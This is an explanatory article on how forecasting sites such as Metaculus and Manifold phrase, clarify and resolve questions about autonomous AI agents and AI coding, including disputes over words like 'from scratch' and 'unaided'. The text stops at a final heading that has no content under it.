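# Resolution criteria of forecasting questions about autonomous AI agents

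## How forecasting platforms pose and settle questions

A forecasting platform is a website where people assign probabilities to future events and later learn how accurate they were. On Metaculus, which grew out of the work of the scientists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin, users enter probabilities and the site scores them. On Manifold, users bet play money, and the market price serves as the probability. Both sites carried questions about AI systems that would write large programs, do research or run a business on their own, years before any such system worked well.

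Someone eventually has to decide how a forecasting question resolves. This usually takes minutes for a question about an election. It can be much harder to decide whether an AI agent did a job by itself, and the answer depends on wording that a user chose years earlier without having seen such an agent.

### AI agents before they worked

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on the results. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual construction. A language model by itself only produces text, so an ordinary program, called "scaffolding", connects it to a computer. The scaffolding sends the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and the types of action it can take. The model writes its next action. The scaffolding carries out that action, perhaps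 by running a command or opening a web page, and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model indicates that it has finished, or the run ends because the agent is stuck.

Researchers disagree about what separates an AI agent from a chatbot. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied four tests rather than choosing a definition. The system had to work with little oversight, break a high-level goal into parts, use tools to change its surroundings, and adapt to new tasks. They set a moderate bar for the first test, so an agent could still depend on a person for critical decisions. A forecasting question that mentions "an AI agent" without defining the term therefore leaves open how much the system must do alone.

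Forecasters were interested in machines that do such work well before the word "agent" became fashionable. The research group AI Impacts included writing short, readable Python programs in its list of *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting*. On 31 December 2016, Metaculus opened a much broader question, *When will programs write programs for us?*

Then, in spring 2023, agents became available for anyone to download. On 30 March, the developer Toran Bruce Richards posted Auto-GPT, a program that let the language model GPT-4 prompt itself in a loop (Kahn, 2023, *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*). A similar program, BabyAGI, followed on 2 April (Latent Space, *The Anatomy of Autonomy*). Its author, the investor Yohei Nakajima, had wanted GPT-4 to run a whole company, then decided that the system would work better on single tasks. His original version proposed steps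 but did not execute them; other developers added that ability. Within two weeks people were posting videos of agents that looked for sales leads, and several had used agents to write, test and debug software.

A reviewer for Tom's Hardware spent a couple of weeks with both programs and found no practical use that either handled well, partly because the agents kept going after making a mistake. Later that year, Kinniment and colleagues tried four agents on twelve tasks, and the agents completed only the easiest. People writing questions in 2023 could therefore see demonstrations of agents apparently doing whole jobs as well as tests in which agents failed at much smaller tasks.

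### The parts of a question

A binary question has the answer Yes or No. A user called Adrian (2015) posted one of the earliest about AI on Metaculus, *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human*, which concerned the board game Go. It opened on 22 December 2015, took forecasts until 1 March 2016 and resolved Yes two weeks later, with the community prediction (a median of users' forecasts, weighted towards recent ones) at 90%. There was little room for dispute because a game of Go has a winner.

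A date question concerns when something will happen, and forecasters answer it with a probability distribution over dates. For the 2016 question about programs that write programs, 170 forecasters arrived at a median of 16 November 2026, with a quarter of the probability before 27 March 2023 and a quarter after July 2032. Metaculus resolved it to 7 July 2021, earlier than the middle half of that distribution. The answer to a date question is the day the conditions were met, even if the decision comes much later. This can be awkward for questions about agents, because a capability may emerge gradually over several product releases and the person resolving the question still has to name a day. If the wording points only to a period, such as a month, Metaculus uses the midpoint of that period by default.

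A question's page has a title, a background section and resolution criteria, which state what must happen for each outcome to be declared. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell authors to make the title match the criteria and to move tedious detail into fine print. The site's approval checklist for moderators calls for absolute dates instead of phrases like "in this century". On the site, "before June 30" means before the first moment of June 30 in Coordinated Universal Time.

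Each question also has a closing date, after which nobody can forecast, and a resolution date, which on Metaculus is often only an estimate of when the answer will be known. The two dates can be years apart. Anthony, another Metaculus user, posed the question *Reliable automatic coding of described rules by 2030?*, which in October 2024 was closed but unresolved, with a forecast of 63%. That figure reflects what 108 people thought when forecasting closed, so it does not account for anything agents have done since.

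### Who declares the outcome

Resolving a question means declaring its outcome, after which the platform scores the forecasts or pays the bets. The two sites have different people resolve questions.

On Metaculus, any logged-in user can propose a question, and moderators select and edit the proposals. Before forecasting starts, the question's creator loses control of the text, and from then on only administrators can edit it. Only administrators can resolve questions, except for a few important ones that Metaculus assigns to a resolution council, a named person or panel that decides how the question resolves.

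On Manifold, the question's creator decides how it resolves and "is free to use their judgment", according to the site's FAQ. This permits questions that no outsider could settle, such as whether the creator will enjoy something. Traders bet mana, a currency they cannot convert to cash. Each share in the winning answer pays one mana, so a trader who buys 100 Yes shares at 75% risks 75 mana to receive 100. The creator can also resolve a Yes/No market to a percentage, which splits the payout. Only moderators or staff can choose N/A, which cancels the market and reverses its trades.

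Creators once had even more control over how their markets resolved. Manifold's 2022 *Community FAQ* answered "Nothing" to the question of what happens if a creator resolves a market wrongly. It advised traders to check a creator's history before trading, and it allowed creators to bet in their own markets. Manifold's rules now let moderators correct a resolution that everyone agrees is wrong, but they must leave alone one that is open to interpretation and defensible, "even if poorly". If a creator has disappeared and the criteria are unclear, three moderators must all agree on a reading; otherwise, they resolve the market N/A. In its *Guidance for running a market*, Manifold also expects creators to clarify vague criteria and not to exploit technicalities in their own markets.

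A trader on Manifold is therefore forecasting both the event and how the question's creator will judge it. Metaculus tries to make the second forecast unnecessary by requiring its administrators to follow rules.

### How Metaculus reads a question

Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a contract. Forecasters make their predictions based on a shared text, so it would be unfair to judge them by a different one afterwards. Most of the site's other rules follow from this principle.

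An administrator resolving a question starts with the criteria. The background section informs forecasters, and the criteria take precedence where the two conflict. If the background describes agents that run for weeks unattended but the criteria require only a working program, a working program is enough. In older questions, and rarely in recent ones, the background may help explain what the criteria leave out.

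If a question's text has a fault and the question is still open, Metaculus administrators can issue a clarification. They mainly consider fairness to people who have already forecast, since a change of meaning can ruin the score of a forecast that was reasonable when it was made. A clarification is easiest to justify soon after the question opens, when everyone can update with little loss. It is also appropriate when the criteria contradict each other, or when it adds a missing detail without changing the meaning much. Users who spot a problem do best to raise it early, because Metaculus demands stronger evidence for complaints first made after the question closes.

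The source a question relies on can also shut down or change its method. If a public leaderboard of coding agents shuts down and the criteria do not cover this, administrators look for a functional equivalent and may annul the question if they cannot find one. If the leaderboard changes its method slightly, they use the new figures, but after a large change they prefer figures produced the old way. Metaculus can also re-resolve a question if it later discovers an error.

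Some questions survive none of this. Metaculus then has two outcomes besides Yes and No:

- **Ambiguous** is for a question whose text is clear but whose facts nobody can establish, for instance because reports conflict or an expected source has vanished.
- **Annulled** is for a question whose facts are clear but whose text does not settle them, either because it was underspecified or because an assumption behind it failed.

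Metaculus does not score questions resolved as Ambiguous or Annulled, which leaves gaps in forecasters' track records. It introduced the Annulled label in April 2023. Before then, it resolved questions as Ambiguous whether the problem lay in the evidence or the wording, so that label on an older question does not show which it was.

One of the programming questions, LordNPython's *When will a free and public AI be able to write working* (2023), concerned programs of 50,000 lines or more. It opened on 13 June 2023 and was due to stay open until 2050. Metaculus annulled it on 25 June 2024, when the community median was 28 July 2026, and none of its 38 forecasters gained or lost anything by it.

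### Questions with no route to No

Metaculus also allows questions with what it calls imbalanced outcomes, as long as the text gives a clear way to reach each answer. Many questions lean towards No because they set a high burden of proof, or because finding the evidence for a Yes would take a lot of research. For example, "Will a company publish a recording of an agent doing X before 2026?" leans towards No but is acceptable, because the answer is No if no recording has appeared by the start of 2026.

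The question "Does any laboratory secretly have an agent that can do X?" can realistically resolve only as Yes or Annulled, because a leak could establish Yes but the absence of a leak would not establish No. This distorts the forecasts. On an ordinary question, a forecaster who thinks the chance of Yes is 30% but enters 99% would score badly in the other 70% of cases. If Metaculus annuls the question in all of those cases, the penalty disappears, and 99% becomes the best entry whatever the forecaster believes. Metaculus annuls such a question even if a leak establishes Yes, because letting the Yes stand would reward everyone who had worked this out.

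A question such as "Can an AI agent do X?" can be hard to settle because an agent may have an ability that nobody has tested. A deadline helps only if the criteria also require the question to resolve No when no qualifying demonstration has appeared by then.

### One event, four outcomes

An invented case shows how much a question's resolution can depend on its wording and the evidence. The binary question is "Will an AI agent build and open an online shop without human help before July 1, 2024?" In June 2024, a start-up tells an agent to open a shop selling mugs. The agent designs the site, writes the descriptions and sets up payments. When the payment company demands proof of identity, an employee holds a passport up to a camera. The shop opens and sells mugs. No other agent does anything similar before the deadline.

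| Treatment of help in the criteria | Evidence available | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks do not count as help | A full log, showing the passport check and no other human action | Yes |
| Any human action after the first instruction counts as help | The same log | No |
| Any human action except an identity check counts as help | No log; staff give conflicting accounts of whether somebody also repaired the checkout page | Ambiguous |
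| "Without human help", with no definition | The full log | Annulled |

The employee does the same thing in every row. The last outcome is the least certain, because administrators may decide that one reading of "help" clearly fits the criteria and resolve the question accordingly. If a forecaster had asked about identity checks in the first week, the administrators might have clarified the criteria then and not had to choose between readings later.

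On Manifold, the fourth version would probably resolve differently. The creator could choose Yes, No or a percentage in between, and moderators would let any defensible choice stand.

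## Choosing between the literal wording and the purpose

An AI system can meet a question's criteria without doing what the question's creator was curious about, and the reverse also happens. Charles Dillon reviewed 259 questions for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*. In one of them, a system had reached the required technical standard, but the wording also required someone to submit the result to a journal and nobody had, so forecasters who thought only about the technology got the question wrong.

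Whoever resolves such a question must first decide whether to follow its literal wording or what its author meant. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a contract, which supports following the wording. That seems right in the journal case, because a forecaster who lowered their probability because of the requirement had read the question properly.

The decision is harder when the wording allows more than one reading, and a single decision can affect what people conclude about forecasting in general. Dillon found five date questions that forecasters had given at least a 75% chance of resolving by the time of the review. Only two had resolved, which might suggest that forecasters expected AI to advance too quickly. But commenters thought a third question should already have resolved, and Dillon accepted that three out of five would be considerably weaker evidence of that.

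### Programs that write programs

Forecasting on *When will programs write programs for us?* closed on 1 January 2020, before OpenAI released GPT-3, the first language model to become widely known for its versatility. Forecasters had therefore not yet seen modern language models write code. Metaculus resolved the question to 7 July 2021, more than five years before the median forecast.

On the same day, OpenAI released a paper about Codex, a language model it had trained further on public code. Codex is the obvious candidate for what triggered the resolution, though the only evidence is the matching date. If Codex was the trigger, did it do what the question's title suggests?

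Codex wrote short Python programs from docstrings, the descriptions that programmers put inside their code. OpenAI's *Evaluating large language models trained on code* (2021) reports that Codex solved 28.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a new test set, with one attempt at each. GPT-3 solved none, and GPT-J, another language model, solved 11.4%. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex produced a working solution to 70.2% of them. It struggled with docstrings that described long chains of operations.

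If "programs write programs for us" means that a program sometimes turns a description into working code, Codex qualifies. But so does GPT-J, and the title gives no reason to set the threshold between GPT-J's 11.4% and Codex's 28.8%. If the title means that people can hand over the work of programming, Codex fell far short. It usually failed at its first attempt even on small, self-contained problems, and a person still had to divide a larger program into pieces, describe each piece and check the resulting code.

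Metaculus' *When will AI arrive?* (2017) gives some evidence of the purpose of *When will programs write programs for us?* It was published two days after that question opened, and introduced a series of 16 questions called "AI Milestones". It grouped a question on "low-level programming", almost certainly this one, with others on speech transcription and a chatbot prize, as tests of virtual assistants and similar products. An assistant that writes small functions on request fits that description well, so a resolution based on Codex would have matched the question's purpose better than the grander idea in its title.

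The exact resolution date would still depend on the wording. Codex existed before OpenAI published the paper, and a separate version of it powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers. Criteria that required only that a capable system exist would be met earlier than criteria that required published results. The difference hardly matters here, because the forecasts were spread over decades.

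### "From scratch"

The same announcement described a much more ambitious question about AI that could write programs "as capable as contemporary programmers of AI systems". Metaculus expected such an AI to be capable of recursive self-improvement, in which each system builds a better successor, or at least to cause a rapid spread of systems with human-level ability.

The site's question is *When will AIs program programs that can program AIs?*, but its criterion is narrower. The question resolves on the date when an AI system exists that could, "if it chose to", comply with a request for a "general-purpose programming system". That programming system must itself be able to produce, "from scratch", a deep-learning system that turns human speech into text. No AI has to actually carry out the request.

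Colbourn (2026), in *AI Risk timelines*, used forecasts of human-level AI to call for an urgent global pause in its development. In January 2026, a commenter called fergusq replied that the questions behind such forecasts often failed to measure what people cared about, and gave the question with this wording as an example.

According to fergusq, people in the question's comment section had argued that AI already met the condition. Their argument starts with the transcriber, which anyone can build by downloading good speech datasets from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, and training a standard neural network on them. The training program takes fewer than 100 lines, and any modern coding model can write it. The network learns to transcribe speech without starting from somebody else's trained model, so the coding model has produced it "from scratch".

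For the next step, building the programmer, fergusq proposed the same method. An AI could train a new coding model on standard collections of text and code. This would require more computing power than most people could afford, but the criterion has no cost limit.

The part about the transcriber is convincing, but the part about the programmer relies more heavily on the word "could". A large training run requires somebody to write the code, notice when the run goes wrong and fix it, and fergusq did not cite an AI that had done all this. But the wording may not require a training run. In the request, "from scratch" describes how the programmer writes the transcriber, not how the first AI builds the programmer. If an AI may build a "programming system" by attaching an existing coding model to some scaffolding, this step becomes much easier.

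In contrast, fergusq suggested that forecasters might take "from scratch" to mean that the AI must invent a new architecture, the basic design of the neural network, instead of copying a known one. This would make the question more useful, because an AI that could do it might help researchers find better architectures. The background section supports this reading. According to that section, an AI able to design systems that design other systems could presumably also design upgrades to itself. Reproducing a standard speech recogniser would be little evidence of that ability.

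However, fergusq also found a flaw in the background's reasoning. An AI may be able to build a system to a known specification and still be unable to improve on it. Requiring a novel architecture would not solve this, since a coding model can easily make one up that runs but performs badly. Recursive self-improvement requires the new system to be better than the old one, and the criterion does not include that condition. So even the stricter interpretation of "from scratch" does not fully serve the question's purpose, and an administrator would have to add a requirement that forecasters never saw.

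### Forecasters answering different questions

From this, fergusq concluded that forecasters were interpreting the question differently, that their shared forecast was unreliable, and that the question "doesn't really forecast anything". In fergusq's view, people could only guess at the original intention.

The 2017 announcement makes the intention clearer. But it doesn't justify counting the forecast as correct, because it is not part of the question, and someone who joined in 2025 had no reason to have read it.

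In November 2025, the last date for which its forecast is known, the question was open and had 626 forecasters. Their median was 4 April 2028, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 22 March 2026 to February 2033. This spread of nearly seven years could come from disagreement about the wording, or from uncertainty about the technology among people who agreed on the wording. Nobody appears to have asked the forecasters which reading they used, so the evidence that they interpreted the question differently comes mainly from the comments.

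If forecasters were split over the wording, the median could be quite misleading. Imagine 100 forecasters who each enter a single year. Forty think that AI already meets the condition and enter 2026, the earliest year available. The other sixty think the AI must invent a new architecture, and their answers are spread evenly from 2027 to 2036, six per year. The median of all 100 answers is 2028, which only six people chose. The median for the sixty is the end of 2031. If twenty of them changed their minds about the wording and switched to 2026, the overall median would jump to 2026 without any news about AI.

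A careful forecaster can still estimate how likely the administrators are to adopt each reading and weight the dates accordingly, so "doesn't really forecast anything" is an overstatement. The result is a reasonable forecast of how Metaculus will resolve the question, but a poor one of when AI will start to improve itself, which is what someone in Colbourn's position would want to know.

Colbourn asked what a better question would look like. Since Colbourn's main concern was automated AI research, fergusq suggested forecasting that directly and requiring significant, measurable breakthroughs. fergusq admitted that defining these would take a lot of work. Colbourn also saw a risk that waiting for proof could mean waiting too long, if the danger begins when AI can do research as well as the best people at AI companies.

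### What the system already knows

The dispute over "from scratch" is partly about how much an AI may borrow from existing work. Other wordings raise the same issue less obviously.

In a 2016 survey, AI researchers predicted when AI would reach various milestones. Two people who later judged the results initially disagreed about the milestone for writing good Python code, according to a comment on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress*. The criteria described a system "given only" certain information, beginning with a specification of what counts as a sorted list. A user may give a language model only the specification, but the model has probably been trained on thousands of programs that sort lists. The judges therefore have to decide whether "given only" applies to the training data as well as the prompt.

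*Reliable automatic coding of described rules by 2030?* has a similar difficulty. Its tags include the card games Hearthstone and Magic: The Gathering, the programming languages Java and Python, and the company DeepMind. Google DeepMind's *Collectible Card Game to Code Dataset* probably inspired the question. Researchers can use it to train and test programs that turn a card's text into code that carries out its effect. The dataset overlaps strongly with the tags, but this does not prove that the question's creator had it in mind.

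"Described rules" could mean the text of one card or the complete rules of a game. Coding the complete rules is much harder, since the code for every card has to work with all the others. It is also hard to decide what correct code would do, because Magic players sometimes need a judge to interpret a card, and judges draw on precedent and a sense of fairness as well as the printed text. Code that follows the text exactly might therefore break the game as people play it.

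A more recent experiment shows what a borderline case might look like. In March 2026, a researcher at METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents, had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 program two turn-based card games. The researcher thought the full games, with graphics and animation, would take an experienced software engineer a few months and were far beyond current AI, so the test used simplified versions that had only the core mechanics and ran in a text window. To the researcher's surprise, the model produced versions that were mostly playable, though very rough. About two hours of play with each revealed many omissions.

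Someone could easily cite this work to help settle the Metaculus question, though that was not its aim. A supporter of Yes could point out that the model had turned the rules of two games into working code. A sceptic could reply that both games have detailed wikis and that people discuss them widely online, so the model may have relied on what it already knew. A newly invented game would be a better test if the question's purpose is to find out whether AI can understand an unfamiliar description. But if the purpose is to find out whether AI can save programmers work, it does not matter where the model learned the rules.

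The question was still unresolved in October 2024. More capable models make a Yes easier to defend, but whoever resolves the question must still decide which of these purposes the word "described" should serve.

### Fifty thousand lines

LordNPython asked when a "free and public" AI would write "working" programs of at least 50,000 lines. This question looks more precise because it contains a number. It was annulled for reasons that are not known, and the annulment alone does not show whether the wording was flawed or an assumption had failed.

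The wording could have caused disputes, but this is not evidence that any of them led to the annulment. Under a literal count of lines, a program that repeats itself thousands of times would qualify. The number was presumably meant to indicate complexity, and a skilled programmer might solve the same problem in far fewer lines. "Free and public" could describe a model that anyone can download, or a website that allows a few free requests a day. A forecaster has to predict when such a product will appear, even though either kind of access has little to do with how well AI can program.

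The word "working" may matter most. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI often succeeds at very large software engineering tasks when people can check the results easily and cheaply and the work does not need many new ideas. Suppose an AI writes 50,000 lines of code that pass a thorough set of automatic tests. The program could count as working because it passes the tests, or only if people can use it for its intended job, which the tests may not fully cover. The first reading could produce a considerably earlier date because it favours the kind of task at which Redwood Research found AI to be strongest.

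### Listing and testing the readings

A person who has to resolve one of these questions can avoid a good deal of argument by working in this order:

1. **List the readings.** Write down each meaning that a reasonable forecaster might have given to the disputed words, including the inconvenient ones. The comments are a good place to look, because they show how people understood the question before the outcome was at stake.
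2. **Check which ones the text permits.** Drop any reading that requires an extra condition or makes part of the criterion pointless. The purpose can help to choose between the readings that remain, but it cannot bring back one that the words exclude.
3. **Check whether they give different outcomes.** Apply each remaining reading to the same evidence. If the outcome is the same every time, there is no need to choose.

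Here is how the first two steps, and part of the third, might go for "from scratch" in the question about AIs that program AIs:

| Reading | Does the text permit it? | Likely effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| The transcriber starts untrained but may have a standard design | Yes; machine-learning researchers often use the phrase this way | The earliest date |
| The AI must also write the software libraries that the transcriber needs | Yes; programmers sometimes use the phrase this way | Probably later |
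| The AI must invent a new architecture | Possibly; the background supports it | Probably later, although a poor architecture would be enough |
| The AI must produce a system better than itself | No; the criterion contains no such comparison | None |

The third step can make a disagreement irrelevant. Another Metaculus question, discussed under Colbourn's post, required one "unified" system to pass four very different tests. Colbourn thought that only a fairly general AI could do this, but fergusq pointed out that the text did not prevent a company from training one model specifically for the four tests. Colbourn accepted the point and replied that nobody seemed to be doing it. Until somebody does, an administrator does not need to decide whether such a model would count.

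The readings of "from scratch" are harder to reconcile. The standard-design reading is the strongest under Metaculus' rules because it fits the criterion without relying on the background. An administrator who finds the new-architecture reading equally plausible would have grounds to annul the question. Hundreds of people have already made forecasts, so a clarification now would hurt some of them whichever reading was chosen.

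Asking for a date makes the ambiguity worse, because two readings can both be met and still give different dates. If the question had been whether AI would do this before 2040, all three permitted readings might well lead to Yes, and nobody would need to decide what "from scratch" meant.

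## Deciding how much human help is allowed

"From scratch" limits what an AI system may take from existing work. Words such as "unaided", "alone", "autonomously" and "unsupervised" limit what people may do for the system while it works. People who write forecasting questions and surveys have used all four words, usually without listing the kinds of help they had in mind.

Suppose a dentist asks an AI agent for an app that lets patients book appointments. Few people would call setting that goal help, although a twenty-page specification would settle much of the design. The dentist also gives the agent a computer, a hosting account and a credit card. The agent asks permission before it runs certain commands, and the dentist clicks "approve". When some patients cannot log in, the dentist reports the bug. The agent is one of three that the dentist set to work separately, and the dentist keeps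 the best app. The dentist also signs the contract with a payment company, which will not accept an AI's signature.

If a question asks whether an agent made an app "unaided", whoever resolves it must decide whether each of the dentist's actions counts as help. The dentist's choice between three apps is the easiest to overlook, because it leaves no trace in the finished product. If an agent succeeds one time in five and its attempts are independent, making three attempts raises the chance of at least one success from 20% to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A dentist who can recognise a good app has more than doubled the chance of getting one without writing or correcting anything.

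### "Unaided" in the expert surveys

Forecasters probably know the word "unaided" best from surveys of AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence". AI Impacts told respondents in 2016 that this exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts (2022) used the same sentence, and so did the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The 2023 definition leaves "unaided" undefined, though it includes instructions to ignore aspects of tasks where being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as being accepted on a jury, and to think about "feasibility, not adoption".

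Other surveys did not use the word "unaided." *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reprints a questionnaire, sent out more than a decade earlier, that asked about machines able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. A machine that needed a human assistant might have met that criterion. But "unaided," taken literally, is too strict. It holds machines to a higher standard than the workers they are competing with, since surgeons have nurses and programmers have colleagues who review their code.

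The 2023 survey's list of individual tasks is clearer. Seven of them, including building a website that takes payments, require the AI to work with no "more input from humans" once it has the instructions. A Manifold market about building websites later borrowed the phrase. Under this wording, people may put any help they like in the instructions but can't add more afterwards. They may also spend months building a system specially for the task, because Grace and colleagues called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year.

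But this wording has no exception for acts that only a person may perform. The exception for juries applies only to the definition of high-level machine intelligence, not to the tasks. If the payment company asks to see a passport halfway through, showing one is literally more input from a human.

The wording of such an exception also matters. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports a survey that told members of the public to ignore tasks "legally or culturally restricted to humans". That excludes whole tasks, while AI Impacts excluded only aspects of them. AI Impacts' version is more useful for the dentist's app, because an administrator can disregard the signature and still judge the rest of the work.

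Respondents to the 2023 survey may not have read its wording very closely. They gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but of full automation of all occupations only by 2116, though both definitions specify "unaided machines". Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, but suggest that some respondents may have thought about adoption despite the instruction not to. If respondents can overlook an explicit instruction, they are unlikely to have all understood "unaided" in the same way, since the survey did not define it.

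### An app made "alone"

In March 2023 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, posted a series of predictions on Twitter about what neural networks would do by the end of 2025. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) repeats them, and gives more than a 50% chance that neural networks would "autonomously design, code and distribute whole apps (but not the most complex ones)". Ngo expected most of his predictions to come true in about two years, but allowed two and three-quarters because other people would judge them by different standards. About nine months of the forecast were therefore a margin for disputes such as how much human help to allow.

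Manifold's *Neural Nets will be able to design, code and distribute whole apps* made a market out of the prediction. Its title leaves out "autonomously" and the exception for complex apps. Its criteria require the AI to create the app "alone", which they define as follows:

- The AI writes at least 99% of the code.
- People may ask for changes in natural language, especially when users or customers want something.
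- People may do 10% of the tasks that do not involve code, such as deployment and setting up services.
- People may do anything that the AI is not allowed to do, such as setting up legal ownership.

The app must also reach 100,000 users, or 10,000 who pay $1 each, or 1,000 who pay $10 each. A single user who pays $10,000 for a to-do list that everyone else considers worthless does not count, even though the revenue is the same. A bad app that goes viral only because an AI made it does not count either.

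A commenter proposed most of this, including the 99% and all the figures for users and payments. The final criteria differ from that draft in two ways. The draft let people do any work other than "building the app", such as deploying it or opening an account with the payment company Stripe, but the final version lets them do only 10% of such work. The final version also adds the exemption for things the AI is not allowed to do.

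The commenter had a good reason for not worrying too much about the exact figures, which was that the outcome would be obvious either way. No apps would qualify if AI could make only toy ones, and many would if it could make serious ones. This reasoning works if AI goes straight from making toys to making products without human help, but it works less well if people and agents spend a long period building successful apps together, because then almost every candidate is a borderline case.

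Traders on Manifold put the chance at 36% in December 2024. By November 2025 it had fallen to 29%, with 31 traders. That is the last known probability, and the market's resolution is unknown.

Manifold's question on another of Ngo's predictions, *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks*, resolved No on 17 January 2026. One task at which people still beat AI was enough for a No, so the result is little evidence about apps. Here too, a trader had asked whether someone could spend a couple of months perfecting the prompt for each family of tasks, or could only give the instructions a human worker would get. Nobody in the discussion seems to have answered.

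### One per cent of the code, ten per cent of the rest

If an app has 20,000 lines of code, people may write at most 200 of them, or 1%. Suppose they wrote 300, and the AI wrote another 20,000 lines that it later deleted. People then wrote 1.5% of the finished app, which is over the limit, but only 0.75% of all the lines written, which is within it. Measuring the finished app is more natural, but the criteria do not rule out counting the deleted lines too.

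The number of lines is a poor measure of importance. Two hundred lines could contain all the rules about who has paid for what, while the other 19,800 draw menus and buttons. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* grades a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. It marks the forecast false "in the relevant sense" and rejects the number of lines as a relevant measure. Someone resolving the app market could not reject line counts, because the market's creator chose a percentage of the code and gave no other way to measure it.

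The 10% limit is harder to apply because it could refer to tasks or hours. If launching the app involves 20 tasks outside the code, which would take a person 40 hours, the limit is either two tasks or four hours. Someone who does two tasks that take nine hours has done 10% of the tasks but 22.5% of the hours, while someone who does five 12-minute tasks has done 25% of the tasks but 2.5% of the hours.

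A limit on hours of human help makes sense only if it measures every task by how long a person would need, including the tasks the agent did. Otherwise, a fast agent makes the person's share of the work look too large. For example, if an agent finishes 18 of 20 tasks in one hour and a person then spends four hours on the other two, the person has put in 80% of the time, but those two tasks account for only 10% of the time a person would have needed for all 20.

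A person may also do any task that the AI is not allowed to do. If four of the 20 tasks are like this, a person may do all four, plus either two more (10% of all 20) or one more (10% of the remaining 16, rounded down). The market's example is legal ownership, which suggests that the law has to forbid the task, though an app store's rules might reasonably count as well. But if the owner's reluctance to share a password were enough, the owner could exempt any task by refusing to let the AI do it, and the 10% limit would have no effect.

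Help with finding users may be the hardest kind to classify. An owner with a million followers could bring in 100,000 people with one post. The post is a single task that takes a minute, but the app would fail without it. Ngo's prediction included distributing the app, so ignoring the owner's audience seems too generous.

### Asking for changes

The app market puts no limit on requests in plain language. This is arguably reasonable, because human programmers also receive requests all the time, and a client who asks for a change has not written the code.

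Some requests contain much more of the work than others. "Patients want to cancel bookings" leaves the design and the code to the AI. "Cancelling fails because the date is in the wrong format, so convert it before you save it" contains both the diagnosis and the repair. The AI still types the code, so the person's share of the code stays at zero. With enough messages like the second, a skilled programmer could dictate an entire app and still satisfy the 99% condition.

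Under the criteria, a person can do all the talking and pass the results to the AI, which therefore doesn't have to get requirements from managers itself. A sceptic in the market's comments thought success was impossible because an AI could not do this, and because 90% of the effort in designing an app went on reading technical documentation and communicating with people.

Unlimited requests are help in the ordinary sense, but the text explicitly permits them, so whoever resolves the market should allow them. A Yes would then be good evidence that AI can replace people in writing code, but much weaker evidence that it can replace the person directing the work.

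Some other Manifold markets handle such messages differently, though they serve only as comparison cases because they may have opened after 2023. *Will there be entry-level AI coders by 2026?*, which resolved No on 6 January 2026, counted going "back and forth with managers" as part of the job, as it is for a human beginner. A market about small features for Manifold's own site let a reviewer leave "only a few comments". Another market, on whether a widely available AI model would be able to write a sophisticated 2,000-line program on 31 December 2025, originally capped the prompt at 500 words. Its creator then checked a recent piece of similar work, found that 500 words would not have been enough, and promised to raise the limit to 3,000 words or 500 lines. This suggests testing a cap on a real project before anyone forecasts.

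### An operating system with no supervision

Manifold's *When will an AI be able to write an OS from scratch* is far stricter. The AI receives a prompt and must deliver a working operating system in less than a day, "without human feedback, oversight, or assistance". The system has to be roughly as good as Windows 95, run directly on a computer, and keep running through two hours of the game Doom. The AI may use general-purpose software libraries and imitate the structure of an existing operating system, but may not adapt existing operating-system code. It may consult digital copies of human minds, as long as no living person takes part. In October 2025, the market's expected date was 2033.

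The time limit reinforces the ban on help, since even a team that cheated could contribute only a day's work. But preparation does not count towards that day, and the prompt has no maximum length, so somebody could spend months on a detailed design before the AI starts. The criteria also have no rule about failed attempts, so a company could run its agent a hundred times and publish the one success.

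The word "oversight" causes the opposite problem, because it covers people who give the agent no help. An engineer who watches the agent only to stop it if it does something dangerous is still overseeing it. Read literally, criteria that forbid oversight would disqualify that run but accept an identical one that nobody watched. It would be better to forbid intervention instead.

| Kind of help | App market | Operating-system market |
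|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Allowed | Allowed, in a prompt of any length |
| Supplying tools and accounts | Within the 10% for tasks outside the code | Software libraries allowed; accounts not mentioned |
| Approving steps | Not mentioned | Forbidden as oversight |
| Correcting errors | Unlimited requests, plus 1% of the code | Forbidden |
| Choosing among attempts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
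| Doing what the AI is not allowed to do | Allowed | No exception |

### Counting interventions

Question writers could also limit the number of interventions, meaning human actions after the agent starts that can change what it does next. Phrases like "minimal human intervention", which appears in a proposed test of whether an AI can make a million dollars, seem to imply that interventions should be counted but do not give a maximum.

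Imagine that the dentist kept a log of work on the 20,000-line booking app. After the first prompt, the dentist:

- approved 30 commands
- passed on 12 requests from patients
- reported six bugs by describing what went wrong
- sent two messages explaining the cause of a bug and how to fix it
- typed 40 lines of code in one sitting
- completed one identity check.

That makes 52 interventions. If only corrections count, there were nine: the six bug reports, the two explanations and the typed code. Under the app market's terms, the messages don't count and the 40 lines are 0.2% of the code, so the help recorded in the dentist's log would probably not prevent a Yes if the app found enough users and the other work stayed within the market's limit. Under the operating-system market's rule, the first approval would disqualify the agent.

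A bare total is easy to manipulate. The dentist could send all 12 requests in one message, which would cut the total to 41 without reducing the help. Counting requests instead of messages would prevent this. A bare total also treats a click on "approve" as equal to an explanation that may have saved the project. A separate limit for each kind of intervention would avoid that problem.

### What an outsider can check

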